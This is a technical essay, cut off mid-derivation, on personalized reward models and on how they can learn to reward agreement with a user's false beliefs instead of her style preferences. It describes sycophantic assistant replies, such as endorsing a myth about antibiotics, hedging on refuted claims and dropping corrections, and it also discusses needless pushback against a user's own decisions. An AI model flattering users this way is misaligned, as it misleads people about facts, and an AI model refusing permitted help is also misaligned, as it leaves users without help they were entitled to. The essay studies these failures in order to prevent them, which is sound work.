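# Separating style preferences from agreement with the user's beliefs in personalized reward models

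## How a reward model is fitted to one user

A reward model scores an AI assistant's responses. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use the scores to train the assistant or to select among its answers. In a personalized reward model, the score also depends on the user, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. The usual aim is to capture taste, such as how long or formal an answer should be and whether it should be a list, but people's choices also reflect what they believe.

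A hypothetical user named Nora likes short, plain answers. She also believes that antibiotics cure the common cold, which is wrong because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Over several weeks, she asks an assistant about many things, including her colds. Each time, the assistant shows her two answers and she picks one. A developer then fits a reward model to her picks. The model may learn that Nora likes brevity, that she likes hearing she is right about antibiotics, or some blend of the two.

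### From choices to scores

A reward model is fitted to one user from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a record of which response the user chose. Developers ask for choices because almost anyone can rank two answers, whereas people often cannot explain what they like, as Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

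To turn choices into scores, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a short answer has a reward of 2.0 and a long one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that the person will choose the short answer about 82% of the time. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the person picked the short answer and 1.70 if she picked the long one.

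Adding ten points to both rewards would leave the prediction at 0.82, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treat this as a practical problem because choices carry no information about the scale of rewards, so the learned scale can vary widely from user to user and disrupt later training. The formula also leaves out why one response in a pair won and the other lost, an omission that matters more for Nora.

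### One reward per person

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training assistants on people's choices, pools everybody's pairs and fits a single r. Barreto and colleagues argue against this with the example of a subjective question for which 51 percent of users prefer the first answer and 49 percent the second. A system that always gives the first answer disappoints 49 percent of users. One that gives each answer in proportion to the share of users who prefer it disappoints everybody about half the time. A system that chooses after learning who is asking can satisfy them all. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one user wants a formal response and another a casual one, and the pooled model gives both responses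 nearly the same reward.

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more choices than anyone will supply. The common solution splits the reward into a shared part and a small personal part:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

The function φ turns a prompt and response into a short list of numbers, called reward features, that are the same for every user. The vector w_u contains one user weight per feature, which measures how much user u values that feature. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results.

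In a model with two features, brevity and formality, a short, plain answer might have the values (0.9, 0.2) and a long, formal one (0.3, 0.8). If Nora's weights are (2, −1), the short answer has a reward of 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the long one has a reward of −0.2. The difference of 1.8 gives a probability of 0.86 that she chooses the short answer. For a colleague with weights (−1, 2), the probability is 0.14.

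The features in the example are labeled "brevity" and "formality" for convenience. In real models, a neural network is trained on the choices and learns whatever features help predict them. Lee and colleagues describe each feature as a preference style, such as conciseness. That is the hope, but the equation does not restrict features to style.

### Training on many raters, then adapting to one

Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call their version the reward-feature model. Its training data are ordinary RLHF data, except that each choice is labeled with an anonymous ID for the rater who made it. They took Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model, and replaced its final layer with d outputs, one per feature. They then used gradient descent to train the network that computes φ and all the raters' weight vectors at the same time. The shared network has about two billion parameters,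 and each rater's weight vector has d, which is 32 in the version they used for most comparisons. If d and the network are too large for the data, the model can effectively become a separate reward model for each rater, and little of what it learns transfers to anyone else.

Fitting the two parts jointly matters. When the same researchers took a reward model trained without rater labels and refitted only its last layer to each new user, it did about as well as it had without refitting, probably because pooled training had never produced features for the things on which people differ. But joint training could be a problem in Nora's case. If the training raters differed in how much they liked to see their own views confirmed, it could produce a feature for that too.

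Their theory also bears on whom to ask. They derive an upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. For m raters who each judge n pairs, the spread in the data enters the bound through the sum

(1/n) · E[V(ℓ | H)] + V(E[ℓ | H])

where ℓ is the loss, the penalty described above (capped so that it stays finite), and H is a rater drawn at random. The first term measures how much the loss varies from pair to pair for a single rater, and the second how much the average loss varies between raters. More pairs per rater shrink only the first term, so with a fixed group of raters the bound levels off at a constant, however many pairs they judge. More raters drive it towards zero, at a rate of 1/√m. On a fixed budget the bound is lowest with one pair from each of as many raters as possible, though Barreto and colleagues concede that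 this may not be feasible.

When Nora joins, the system keeps the shared features frozen and fits only her weights. It computes the difference φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) for each of her pairs, then uses logistic regression to find the weights that best predict her choices from those differences. The problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

Nora's weights start at (0, 0), so the model gives every pair even odds. She picks the short, plain answer over the long, formal one, a feature difference of (0.6, −0.6). A gradient step of size 1 multiplies this difference by the prediction error, 0.5, and moves her weights to (0.3, −0.3). The predicted probability of her choice rises from 0.50 to 0.59. She may have cared only about length, but the step credited brevity and informality equally because the two answers differed equally in both. Each feature's weight changes in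 proportion to the difference between the responses on that feature, so only further pairs can show which features she cared about.

Barreto and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated users. They defined thirteen measurable properties of a response and let each user like or dislike each property, which makes 8,192 possible users. They trained the reward model on 20 to 100 of these users and adapted it to 500 others. Thirty ranked pairs were enough to predict roughly three quarters of a new user's choices, while a single pair did little better than chance. They note that with so few pairs, many combinations of the thirteen properties explain the same choices.

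The properties are ones a program can count, such as length, average word length, the share of adverbs, and the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. None of them measures whether a claim is true or whether it matches what the user thinks. The closest is the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt, which would tend to be higher in an answer that parrots the user. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few dozen choices are enough to recover a user's taste in surface features, but it doesn't test what happens when the user's beliefs also influence those choices.

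### Other designs

Several groups arrived at the linear form at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so it can represent a dislike of formality only as a positive weight on another feature that rewards informality. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that starts training from a matrix factorization of the table of users' choices. It then picks questions for each new user that reduce the uncertainty about that user's weights, so 10 to 20 answers are enough.

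Shenfeld and colleagues also note that, in the linear form, mixing the features into new ones and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every reward unchanged. They say this makes training unstable, so they add a penalty on large weights. The same ambiguity also weakens a suggestion by Barreto and colleagues that each learned feature can stand for a criterion people use, because the model could make the same predictions whether a feature measured brevity or half brevity and half something else.

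Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, replaces the weighted sum with a hidden vector z, which the reward model takes as an extra input. An encoder network reads a few of the user's past choices and produces a probability distribution over z. Poddar and colleagues say that z could represent a person's lived experience as well as the response style she wants. When data is sparse, z can collapse until it carries almost no information about the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to prevent this.

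Other reward models use a plain-language description of the user. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a summary of the user from her past conversations, and the reward model scores responses with that summary as context. The two models are trained in alternation, and the summarizer gets a higher reward when its summary helps to predict the user's choices. One advantage is that Nora could read and correct her summary. But if a line such as "believes antibiotics cure colds" improved the predictions, training would favour including it.

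### How the reward acts on the assistant

The reward model's scores affect Nora only once they are applied to the responses of a policy, the language model that writes them. The simplest way to do this is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 candidates per prompt, half from each of two Gemma 2 models, and the simulated users preferred the personalized model's selection over the shared model's increasingly often as n grew.

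Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's parameters so that high-reward responses become more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards anything that the reward model happens to overrate, since the learned reward is only a proxy for what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and maximize

E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

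where π is the policy in training, π_ref the starting model, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r_u(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) gives the same relation solved for the reward: β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

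If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1.5, the trained policy favours the higher-scoring one by about 4.5 to 1 when β = 1 and about 20 to 1 when β = 0.5. Nora gets shorter answers if the difference comes from brevity, but she gets bad medical advice more often if it comes from telling her that she is right. The penalty limits both changes equally because it depends only on how far the probabilities move.

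### The risk of sycophancy

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it agrees with or validates a user where it should have corrected or qualified. For example, an assistant would be sycophantic if it assured Nora that antibiotics will clear up her cold. If it instead told her in two plain sentences that they won't, it would be adapting to the style she prefers without changing the facts.

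Barreto and colleagues warn that personalization may reinforce existing points of view through sycophantic behaviour and contribute to polarization and "echo chambers". They recommend rules for data collection that separate genuine disagreement on subjective matters from the denial of facts. They also argue that the policy acts as a safeguard, because if it writes only correct and ethical text, best-of-n selection can do little except choose among styles.

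The argument is sound when its condition holds, but the condition is hard to meet. Suppose that one in twenty of the policy's responses endorses Nora's view of antibiotics. The chance that at least one of four independent candidates endorses it is about 19 percent. With forty candidates, the chance is 87 percent, and a reward model that had learned to favour agreement would tend to select an endorsing response. Reinforcement learning weakens the safeguard further because it can make the policy produce such responses more often.

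## What counts as style, what counts as agreement, and which a reward should learn

A short answer that tells Nora the truth about antibiotics is easy to distinguish from a short answer that flatters her. Many real responses are harder to classify, because an answer can be so brief that it omits the correction or so gentle that she misses it. Deciding whether a reward model has learned her taste or her beliefs requires definitions precise enough to classify these cases.

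### Style, position and agreement

Style is whatever can change in a response without changing its claims or how confidently it states them. The usual examples are tone, length and format. "Antibiotics have no effect on colds, which are viral" and "Sorry, antibiotics won't touch a cold, it's a virus!" differ only in style.

The position of a response is the side it takes on a question. Both sentences take the position that antibiotics don't cure colds, and a reader can see this without knowing who asked. Agreement is a match between that position and the view the user states or seems to hold, so it also depends on the user. Suppose another user, Omar, already knows that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The same answer would agree with his view and disagree with Nora's.

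Some notation makes the difference exact. Let p(x, y) be +1 if response y to prompt x holds that antibiotics cure colds, −1 if it denies this, and 0 if it takes no side. Let b_u be +1 if user u believes that they do and −1 if the user believes that they don't. Agreement is the product

a_u(x, y) = b_u · p(x, y)

The denying answer has p = −1, so agreement is −1 for Nora (b = +1) and +1 for Omar (b = −1).

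In the linear reward models described earlier, all users share the same features and only the weights are personal. Such a model can reward agreement without having a feature for it. A feature that measures a response's position on antibiotics is enough if Nora's weight on it is positive and Omar's is negative. A developer who searched the shared features for one that detects flattery might find nothing, because the agreement comes from multiplying the feature by each user's weight.

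*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of things an assistant can wrongly endorse: factual claims, moral judgments about other people, the user's beliefs about themselves, the user's plans and work, and beliefs about the AI's feelings or its bond with the user. Praise for a weak business plan counts as agreement under this classification, even if the user never said the plan was good.

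Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, make a similar distinction for finished assistants. They separate affective alignment (tone, empathy, rapport) from epistemic alignment (adopting the user's beliefs, or giving way when the user pushes back), and write that personalization would ideally change only the first. This doesn't quite match the distinction between style and position, because they count hedging and deference as affective. Under the definitions used here, a hedge that lowers the stated confidence in a claim changes the substance of the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues are closer to this view, since they list hedged language as a way of agreeing, along with expressing more or less certainty than the evidence warrants in order to match the user's.

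### When agreement is a fault

Nora is right about many things, and an assistant that contradicted her about those would mislead her. Agreement is warranted when the evidence supports the user's view, or when the matter is the user's own to decide, such as whether to repaint the kitchen. Agreement with neither justification is the sycophancy described earlier. A measure that only counts how often an assistant sides with its users can't distinguish warranted agreement from sycophancy.

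Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep them apart by giving each claim a user makes one of seven validity labels. The examples below are theirs, except the one for religious claims, and the last column shows what each label implies for an answer.

| Label | Meaning | Example | What an answer can do without sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun | Agree |
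| Partially valid | Contains truth but lacks an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet | Accept the true part and add what is missing |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall of China is visible from space | Correct it |
| Unsupported | Evidence could in principle back it, but doesn't | Turmeric cures arthritis | Point out that good evidence is lacking |
| Contested | Experts or reasonable people disagree, with evidence on both sides | Remote work is more productive | Describe the disagreement |
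| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith, values or a moral framework | The Sabbath should be a day of rest | Engage respectfully, without endorsing or disputing it |
| Unverifiable | Concerns a personal experience that outsiders cannot check | My boss yelled at me today | Take the report at face value, unless it shows signs of distorted thinking |

Nora's belief about antibiotics is false, so confirming it would be sycophantic. If she had said that colds are viral, the same warm "yes, that's right" would be correct. A reward model should give that second answer a bonus because it is true. A model that gave the bonus because the answer matched Nora's belief would give the same score here, but it would also reward confirming her false belief in her next conversation about antibiotics.

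Bhattacharjee and colleagues also record the opposite fault, needless pushback. For each claim, they separately estimate the harm of agreeing if the user is wrong and of disagreeing if the user is right. Pushback against a correct medical decision can do as much damage as support for a bad one. A developer who penalised all agreement would therefore replace harmful agreement with needless pushback.

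The labels still require judgment. Three of the researchers marked about 300 responses as inappropriate agreement or not, then discussed the cases on which they differed. After the discussion, they split two to one on 28 of the 297 responses that all three had marked yes or no. That is respectable consensus for a concept of this kind, but roughly one response in eleven has no clear answer, even among people who share a definition.

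### Hard cases

Hedging usually changes the substance of a reply, even though it looks like tone. In a worked example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user who has read that vaccines cause autism asks for the mechanism. The reply mentions "various theories" and describes the science as complex and still debated. It never affirms the link, but it presents a refuted claim as contested, and the researchers class it as clearly sycophantic. Other hedges are only polite. "I'm afraid antibiotics won't help" expresses no more doubt than "Antibiotics won't help". As a practical test, a hedge is part of the position if it would change how likely a reader thinks the claim is to be true.

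Warmth is style unless it carries a claim. For example, "That sounds miserable, and antibiotics won't help" makes the same medical claim as "Antibiotics won't help." Bhattacharjee and colleagues count supportive language as a fault only when it endorses or fails to challenge something that needs challenging. In October 2025, OpenAI added similar guidance for responding to users in distress, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The guidance has the assistant acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas.

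But sympathy often contains a claim. In another worked example, a tenant plans to use multiple accounts to wreck the ratings of a landlord who ignored black mold for six months, until the tenant's daughter fell ill. The better reply calls the situation awful and says that the anger makes sense, which is a judgment about whether the anger is justified. It then distinguishes an honest review from a campaign of fake ones. The sycophantic reply moves from much the same sympathy to endorsing the plan, and ends by saying that the landlord "made his choices". So emotional validation can be both style and substance, and a reward for warmth is safe only if it stays the same when the endorsement is removed.

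The same request to leave out caveats can change an answer's style or its substance, depending on the caveat. If Nora asks the assistant to stop reminding her that it is an AI, only the style changes, because she already knows that. If she asks it to drop all qualifications, a partly valid claim about diets may become false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call an omission sycophantic when the assistant leaves out a relevant point because raising it would have been uncomfortable. A reward model outputs only scores, not reasons, so a developer has to look for signs of sycophancy in the scores. One sign is that the reward for leaving out a caveat rises when the caveat would contradict the user's belief.

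A request to leave out a warning about the user's own decision is even harder to judge. In one worked example, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The assistant has already raised concerns, and the user replies that he has done his research and only wants help finding good rates. The researchers fault a reply that lists lenders, and they would have the assistant help with the search only after examining the plan with him. That seems too strict, because the money is his, he has heard the warning, and withholding a list of lenders does not respect his authority over his finances. The reply's fault is its opening, which tells him that he has clearly thought the matter through when the assistant has no grounds for saying so. A reply that repeated the risk in one sentence and then listed the lenders would avoid both flattering and obstructing him.

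The order of objections is usually a matter of style. Two reviews of a user's essay may contain the same praise and the same criticism at the same strength, but one starts with the praise and the other with the criticism. Some people take criticism better after a compliment, and a personalized reward can reasonably learn this. Order is harder to count as style when it changes what the user is likely to read. If a response spends eight paragraphs assuming the user is right and corrects the error in the ninth, the user will probably miss the correction. People who stop early then get a different position from people who finish, so the difference is style only in a technical sense.

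A short answer that drops a correction changes both style and agreement. Suppose Nora, who likes brief replies, asks which antibiotic she should request for her cold, and the assistant replies, "Ask your doctor what's suitable." This leaves uncorrected her belief that an antibiotic would help. Length would be purely a style attribute if shortening an answer kept all its claims, but shortening always removes some, so it matters which ones are removed. "None, colds are viral. Rest and drink fluids" is about as long and keeps the correction. Since a brief and correct answer was available, Nora's preference for brevity can't explain why the evasive one should score higher. Similarly, an answer that avoids technical language can usually omit detail, but it shouldn't omit the "not" that corrects the user.

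A recipe for a religious diet is substance, but it should still depend on the user. An observant Jewish user who asks for a dinner recipe needs a kosher one. The recipe makes no claim about whether God requires the diet, and the claims it does make, such as how long to roast the chicken, are equally true for an atheist. The user's faith matters here as a fact about what will be useful, just as a nut allergy would. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes preference personalisation (length, formality, how technical the answer is) from value personalisation (adapting to the user's ideology or values) and knowledge personalisation (retaining and using information about the user). Knowledge personalisation covers part of this case, because the recipe draws on knowledge of the user's values without arguing for them.

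### What a reward could be required to ignore

"The reward shouldn't depend on what the user believes" can mean several things, with different consequences. We write the reward of response y to prompt x as r(x, y; s, b), where s is the user's style preferences and b is the user's belief about the question.

Belief invariance is the demand that changing only the belief leaves the reward of every response unchanged:

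r(x, y; s, b) = r(x, y; s, b′) for all x, y, b and b′

A weaker requirement, belief invariance on settled questions, applies the same equation only to prompts that ask a question evidence can settle, such as whether antibiotics work against colds. It does not cover the question of whether eating meat is moral.

Indifference between opposite positions sounds similar but compares two responses for one user. If y₊ and y₋ take opposite sides and match in style, then

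r(x, y₊; s, b) = r(x, y₋; s, b)

In other words, a response gets no reward for the side it takes. The table below gives the rewards that three imaginary reward models assign to two answers in the same style, one endorsing the antibiotic myth and one correcting it.

| Reward model | Nora, endorsing | Nora, correcting | Omar, endorsing | Omar, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards agreement | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
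| Rewards truth | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Indifferent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The truth-rewarding model is belief-invariant because it gives the same scores for Nora as for Omar. It still distinguishes between the responses, scoring the correction 1.5 higher for both of them.

Training a policy with a reward model that is indifferent between true and false answers leaves the policy's errors in place. Suppose again that one in twenty of the policy's answers endorses the myth. Under the training objective described earlier, with the drift penalty β set to 1, the agreement-rewarding model raises the share of endorsing answers that Nora gets from 5 percent to about 19 percent, the truth-rewarding model cuts it to about 1.2 percent, and the indifferent model leaves it at 5 percent. Best-of-n selection with the indifferent model doesn't favor true answers either, because it leaves the choice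 between true and false answers to style or chance.

On settled questions, a reward should favour the correct answer rather than be indifferent to which position a response takes. A developer can enforce indifference without finding out which answer is correct, and it rules out one kind of flattery, because the reward can't favour a position for matching the user's. But it also prevents the reward from favouring a correct position over a false one.

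Belief invariance also does not guarantee accuracy. A reward model that scored the endorsing answer 2.0 and the correcting answer 0.5 for everybody, including Omar, would satisfy the equation, but it would be inaccurate rather than sycophantic. Training therefore needs a separate incentive for accuracy as well as invariance. A test that checks only whether scores change with the user's belief will pass a model that is consistently wrong.

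Taken literally, belief invariance also forbids some things that a good teacher does. Omar knows that colds are viral, so a paragraph explaining this wastes his time, but it may be the most useful part of the answer for Nora. A reward should value the paragraph more for her than for him, even though this breaks the equation. The kosher recipe breaks it too, since its value depends on the user's religion. The sensible fix is to hold the user's needs fixed and compare two responses that both address the question, such as an endorsement and a correction of the same length. The margin between them should stay constant as the user's beliefs change. A user's knowledge can still affect how much explanation they need without changing which answer is correct.

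### The argument for ignoring beliefs

The case for belief invariance rests on three premises:

1. A user's belief does not make a claim true.
2. Outside matters of taste, the reward should track the quality of the response, and accuracy is part of quality.
3. Training makes the policy produce more of whatever the reward favours.

If quality doesn't depend on what the user believes, a reward that tracks quality shouldn't depend on those beliefs either. Even a slight preference for agreement in a reward model can do harm, because optimization acts on it repeatedly. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the effect of grading criteria that rewarded agreement grew steadily as training went on.

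The argument is valid only if the user's beliefs cannot affect quality in any other way, and each of the most serious objections describes another way they might.

#### Users as witnesses to their own lives

Nora knows better than anyone else in the conversation whether her throat hurts. When she says that her boss yelled at her, her report is good evidence that he did, and often the only evidence available. Her belief makes the claim more likely to be true, so the best answer depends on it. A reward that ignored her belief would score "I'm sorry, that sounds unpleasant" and "Are you sure he yelled?" equally.

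The objection is correct about experiences, and the label "unverifiable" is meant for them. In their scheme, Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat such a report as grounded in reality by default. They reserve the alternative, "distorted", for claims with features that would worry a mental health professional, such as a belief that large groups are coordinating against the user. A claim that is merely unusual or hard to prove doesn't qualify.

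The objection doesn't support giving users authority over explanations. Nora may accurately remember that she took antibiotics last winter and felt better within a week, but she is no better placed than anyone else to say that the pills caused her recovery, because colds usually clear up on their own. In one worked example, five doctors have pronounced a user healthy, and the user concludes that they are incompetent or hiding something. The recommended reply accepts the symptoms but questions the conclusion, pointing out that five opinions amount to a lot of independent agreement and that stress and anxiety can produce real physical symptoms. Experience and explanation are hard to separate here, and the researchers include a more deferential reply as a borderline case rather than a clear failure.

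If Nora were a pharmacist, her opinion on drug interactions would deserve weight, but it would deserve weight in answers to Omar as well. Good evidence should change the assistant's position for everyone who asks, whereas sycophancy changes it only for the person who holds the belief. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because the assistant may learn of Nora's opinion only in her own conversation. A developer can test which one caused the change by giving the pharmacist's argument to a user who doesn't share her view.

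#### Questions that turn on values

The claim that reward should track quality outside matters of taste assumes that a common standard of quality exists for everything else. There may be no such standard for answers about whether it is wrong to eat meat or how to weigh liberty against equality. Kirk and colleagues observe that people legitimately disagree about the values and ideologies that guide how they communicate, as well as about conversational style.

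Belief invariance is awkward for moral questions because a reward that must be the same for all users favours one side for the whole population, unless it is indifferent between positions. The people whose choices trained the model then decide which side. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argue that ordinary RLHF is already implicit personalization to a small and unrepresentative group. They cite one training set in which five contractors supplied half of the data and another in which about twenty workers supplied 80 percent.

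This is a strong objection to unrestricted belief invariance, and the best reply is to restrict it. On settled questions, the reward should be the same for all users and favour the accurate answer. On questions of value, rewarding positions equally is a reasonable default because there is no agreed truth to sacrifice. Some defend letting each user's reward favour that user's own values instead, and the evidence doesn't settle which approach is better. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists political discussion among the cases that need a default, since a neutral stance can conflict with helping the user explore ideas freely.

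If invariance applies only to settled questions, someone has to sort the questions, and many mix settled facts with values. A user who opposes a new vaccine mandate may have a view about bodily autonomy, which is a matter of values, and a view about how often the vaccine causes heart inflammation, which is a matter of fact. The assistant can be neutral or sympathetic about the first and still give the correct rate for the second. A reward model that scores the whole answer with a single number can't easily make that distinction. If it learns that this user likes answers sympathetic to her politics, nothing in the single score prevents it from also rewarding statistics skewed toward her views.

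#### Minority views

A related complaint is that a common standard of quality tends to be the majority's standard. Majorities, including majorities of experts, have sometimes been wrong. Kirk and colleagues see one benefit of personalization as letting groups that current systems represent badly help shape the technology through their own feedback. A reward that ignores what these users believe might deny them that chance.

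The complaint applies most strongly to careless labelling. Someone who marks every unfamiliar claim as invalid will build conventional prejudice into the reward as if it were accuracy. The labels for unsupported and contested claims partly guard against this, because they allow an answer to describe the evidence as thin or divided without declaring the claim false.

The demand for representation gives less support to rewarding agreement than it first appears to. A minority view is represented when its best arguments appear in answers to anyone who asks about the subject. If they appear only in answers to people who already hold the view, the majority never hears them. Kirk and colleagues list such echo chambers among the risks of personalization. A belief-invariant reward can meet the demand for representation, which concerns the range of positions that the policy can state fairly. Participation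 is a separate issue, because a group whose members are missing from the training data needs more of them in the data, whatever form the reward takes.

#### Users who want an ally

Finally, some people want help winning an argument, or a sympathetic listener at the end of a bad day, rather than an impartial adviser. Kirk and colleagues count control over the model's behaviour as a benefit of personalization, which they list under autonomy. If a user sincerely prefers an assistant that takes her side, it is no objection that training strengthens this tendency, because she gets more of what she asked for.

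Much of what people want from an ally is compatible with belief invariance. A student preparing for a debate can ask for the strongest case for nuclear power, and the assistant should write it equally well whether the student supports or opposes nuclear power. The instruction fixes the side, and the reward can measure how well the response carries out the instruction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly say that a model endorses something only when it speaks as itself, so text written on the user's behalf falls outside their definition of sycophancy. But they count it as indirect agreement when the assistant drafts a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications. A sensible dividing line is whether the request makes the one-sidedness plain, as it does for a debate speech but not for a job application, which presents its claims as fact to an employer who will rely on them.

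The harder case is a user who never asks the model to take her side but keeps choosing responses that do, because a personalized reward model learns from those choices. OpenAI's scheme for ranking instructions gives each one a level of authority, from root at the top through system, developer and user down to guideline. An explicit request can override a user-level default, but implicit signals, such as context or the user's history, can override only guidelines. OpenAI adds that personalization in its own consumer products should never override a principle above the guideline level. Weights fitted to a user's past choices are an implicit signal. By that logic, they could set the length of her answers but could not change anything the scheme places higher, however consistent her choices were. OpenAI wrote the scheme for the behaviour of assistants, not for reward models, but the reason behind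 it, that people should have to ask for the more consequential changes, applies to both.

What people choose now can also differ from what they want overall. Kelley and Riedl built a benchmark from 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to get fit without injury but preferring extreme workouts. Nora's goal is presumably to get over her cold. Choosing the answer that says she is right about antibiotics improves her mood in the moment, but a reward model fitted to that choice will reward such answers as if they served her goal.

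Supporters of this reply should admit that it can be paternalistic, since "You don't really want that" is the standard excuse for paternalism. OpenAI says it puts as many of its rules as possible at the guideline level partly to avoid being paternalistic. The reply is safest where the user has stated the goal herself, or where nearly anyone would share it, as with not taking useless medicine. It is hardly convincing for a bereaved user who wants comfort and no analysis, and such comfort rarely depends on a false claim anyway.

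Supporters of belief invariance can also overstate the danger from training. The premise that the policy does more of what the reward favours doesn't establish how much more. Suppose the truth-rewarding model in the table added 0.5 to answers that agree with the user. The score of Nora's endorsing answer would rise from 0.5 to 1.0, still well below the correction's 2.0. After training, endorsements would make up about 1.9 percent of answers instead of 1.2 percent, which is still lower than before training. The bonus is harmful mainly on questions where the reward model is unsure of the truth and gives both answers nearly the same score, because agreement then determines which answer scores higher. Those tend to be the questions on which a user most needs an independent opinion.

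### Who decides what is settled

These objections are weaker against belief invariance when it applies only to settled questions, but that restriction gives considerable power to whoever decides which questions are settled. Kirk and colleagues propose governing personalization in three tiers. National or supranational rules would set limits that nobody can waive. Within those limits, the provider could add restrictions or requirements, and users could then tailor the model within the provider's rules. For most subjects, a rule about beliefs and facts would probably belong in the provider's tier, since few legislatures will want to rule on individual factual questions.

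OpenAI's recent changes roughly follow this pattern, in which users choose the manner and the company decides how facts are treated. ChatGPT's settings let people choose a base style and tone and adjust qualities such as warmth and emoji use. The *Model Spec* covers how to respond to a false or unsupported premise, and OpenAI revised that guidance in August 2026. The document describes intended behaviour, and in the 2025 edition the company acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully match it.

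A provider's list will contain mistakes, and some will most harm the groups that Kirk and colleagues worry about. The annotation scheme by Bhattacharjee and colleagues helps here because each validity label comes with a written justification. A user who thinks a claim was wrongly marked invalid can dispute the stated reason, which is much harder to do with a number inside a reward model.

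## Why a user's choices can leave the two indistinguishable

A developer can only estimate from Nora's picks how much of her reward comes from style and how much from agreement. If the answer that agreed with her was always the shorter one too, the developer can't tell whether she preferred brevity or agreement, no matter how many picks she made.

### Three explanations for the same choices

Take a reward with two features:

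r(x, y) = w_s · s(y) + w_a · a(x, y)

Here s is 1 for the shorter answer in a pair and 0 for the longer one, and a is 1 if the answer agrees with Nora's view and 0 if it dissents. Suppose that in every pair she has seen, the shorter answer agreed with her and the longer one dissented, and that she picked the shorter one 88 percent of the time. The two rewards in each pair differ by w_s + w_a. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, her choices fix this sum at about 2 but do not determine how it divides between w_s and w_a.

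| Weights (brevity, agreement) | Chance she picks short and agreeing over long and dissenting | Chance she picks short and dissenting over long and agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A developer who tested these three models on new pairs of the same kind would find them equally accurate. The models differ only on crossed pairs, in which the short answer disagrees with the user and the long one agrees.

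Lopsided data of this kind can easily arise, because correcting a belief takes more explanation than confirming it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, similarly note that answers are rarely both complete and succinct, since complete answers usually need elaboration. They treat preference learning as a causal inference problem and point out that nobody can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features.

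Nora's questions also make the two harder to tell apart. Because she believes that antibiotics cure colds, she asks which one to request, not whether they work. Her belief therefore affects both the prompts in her data and her choices, so it is a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated confounding with a public dataset in which some labels reflect how helpful a response is and others how harmless. They trained three reward models on data in which each objective appeared only with its own type of prompt. All three scored just under 55 percent when the pairings were switched.

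Training still gives Nora definite weights, because gradient descent from zero moves both weights equally and arrives at (1, 1). But the even split comes from the scale of the features, not from her choices. If the network encoded agreement as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, the same procedure would attribute 0.4 of the reward difference to brevity and 1.6 to agreement. The model would then predict a 23 percent chance that she would choose a short, dissenting answer over a long, agreeing one.

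The error becomes harmful when a policy is trained to maximize the learned reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that optimizing a misidentified reward pushes a policy away from the behaviour the reward was trained on and towards behaviour for which the learned reward is high but the true reward is low. In Nora's case, the policy could start writing long answers that flatter her, a combination she never got to judge.

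Crossed pairs provide the missing comparison. Suppose Nora takes the short answer 9 times in 10 when it agrees with her and 6 times in 10 when it dissents. Inverting the sigmoid gives two equations:

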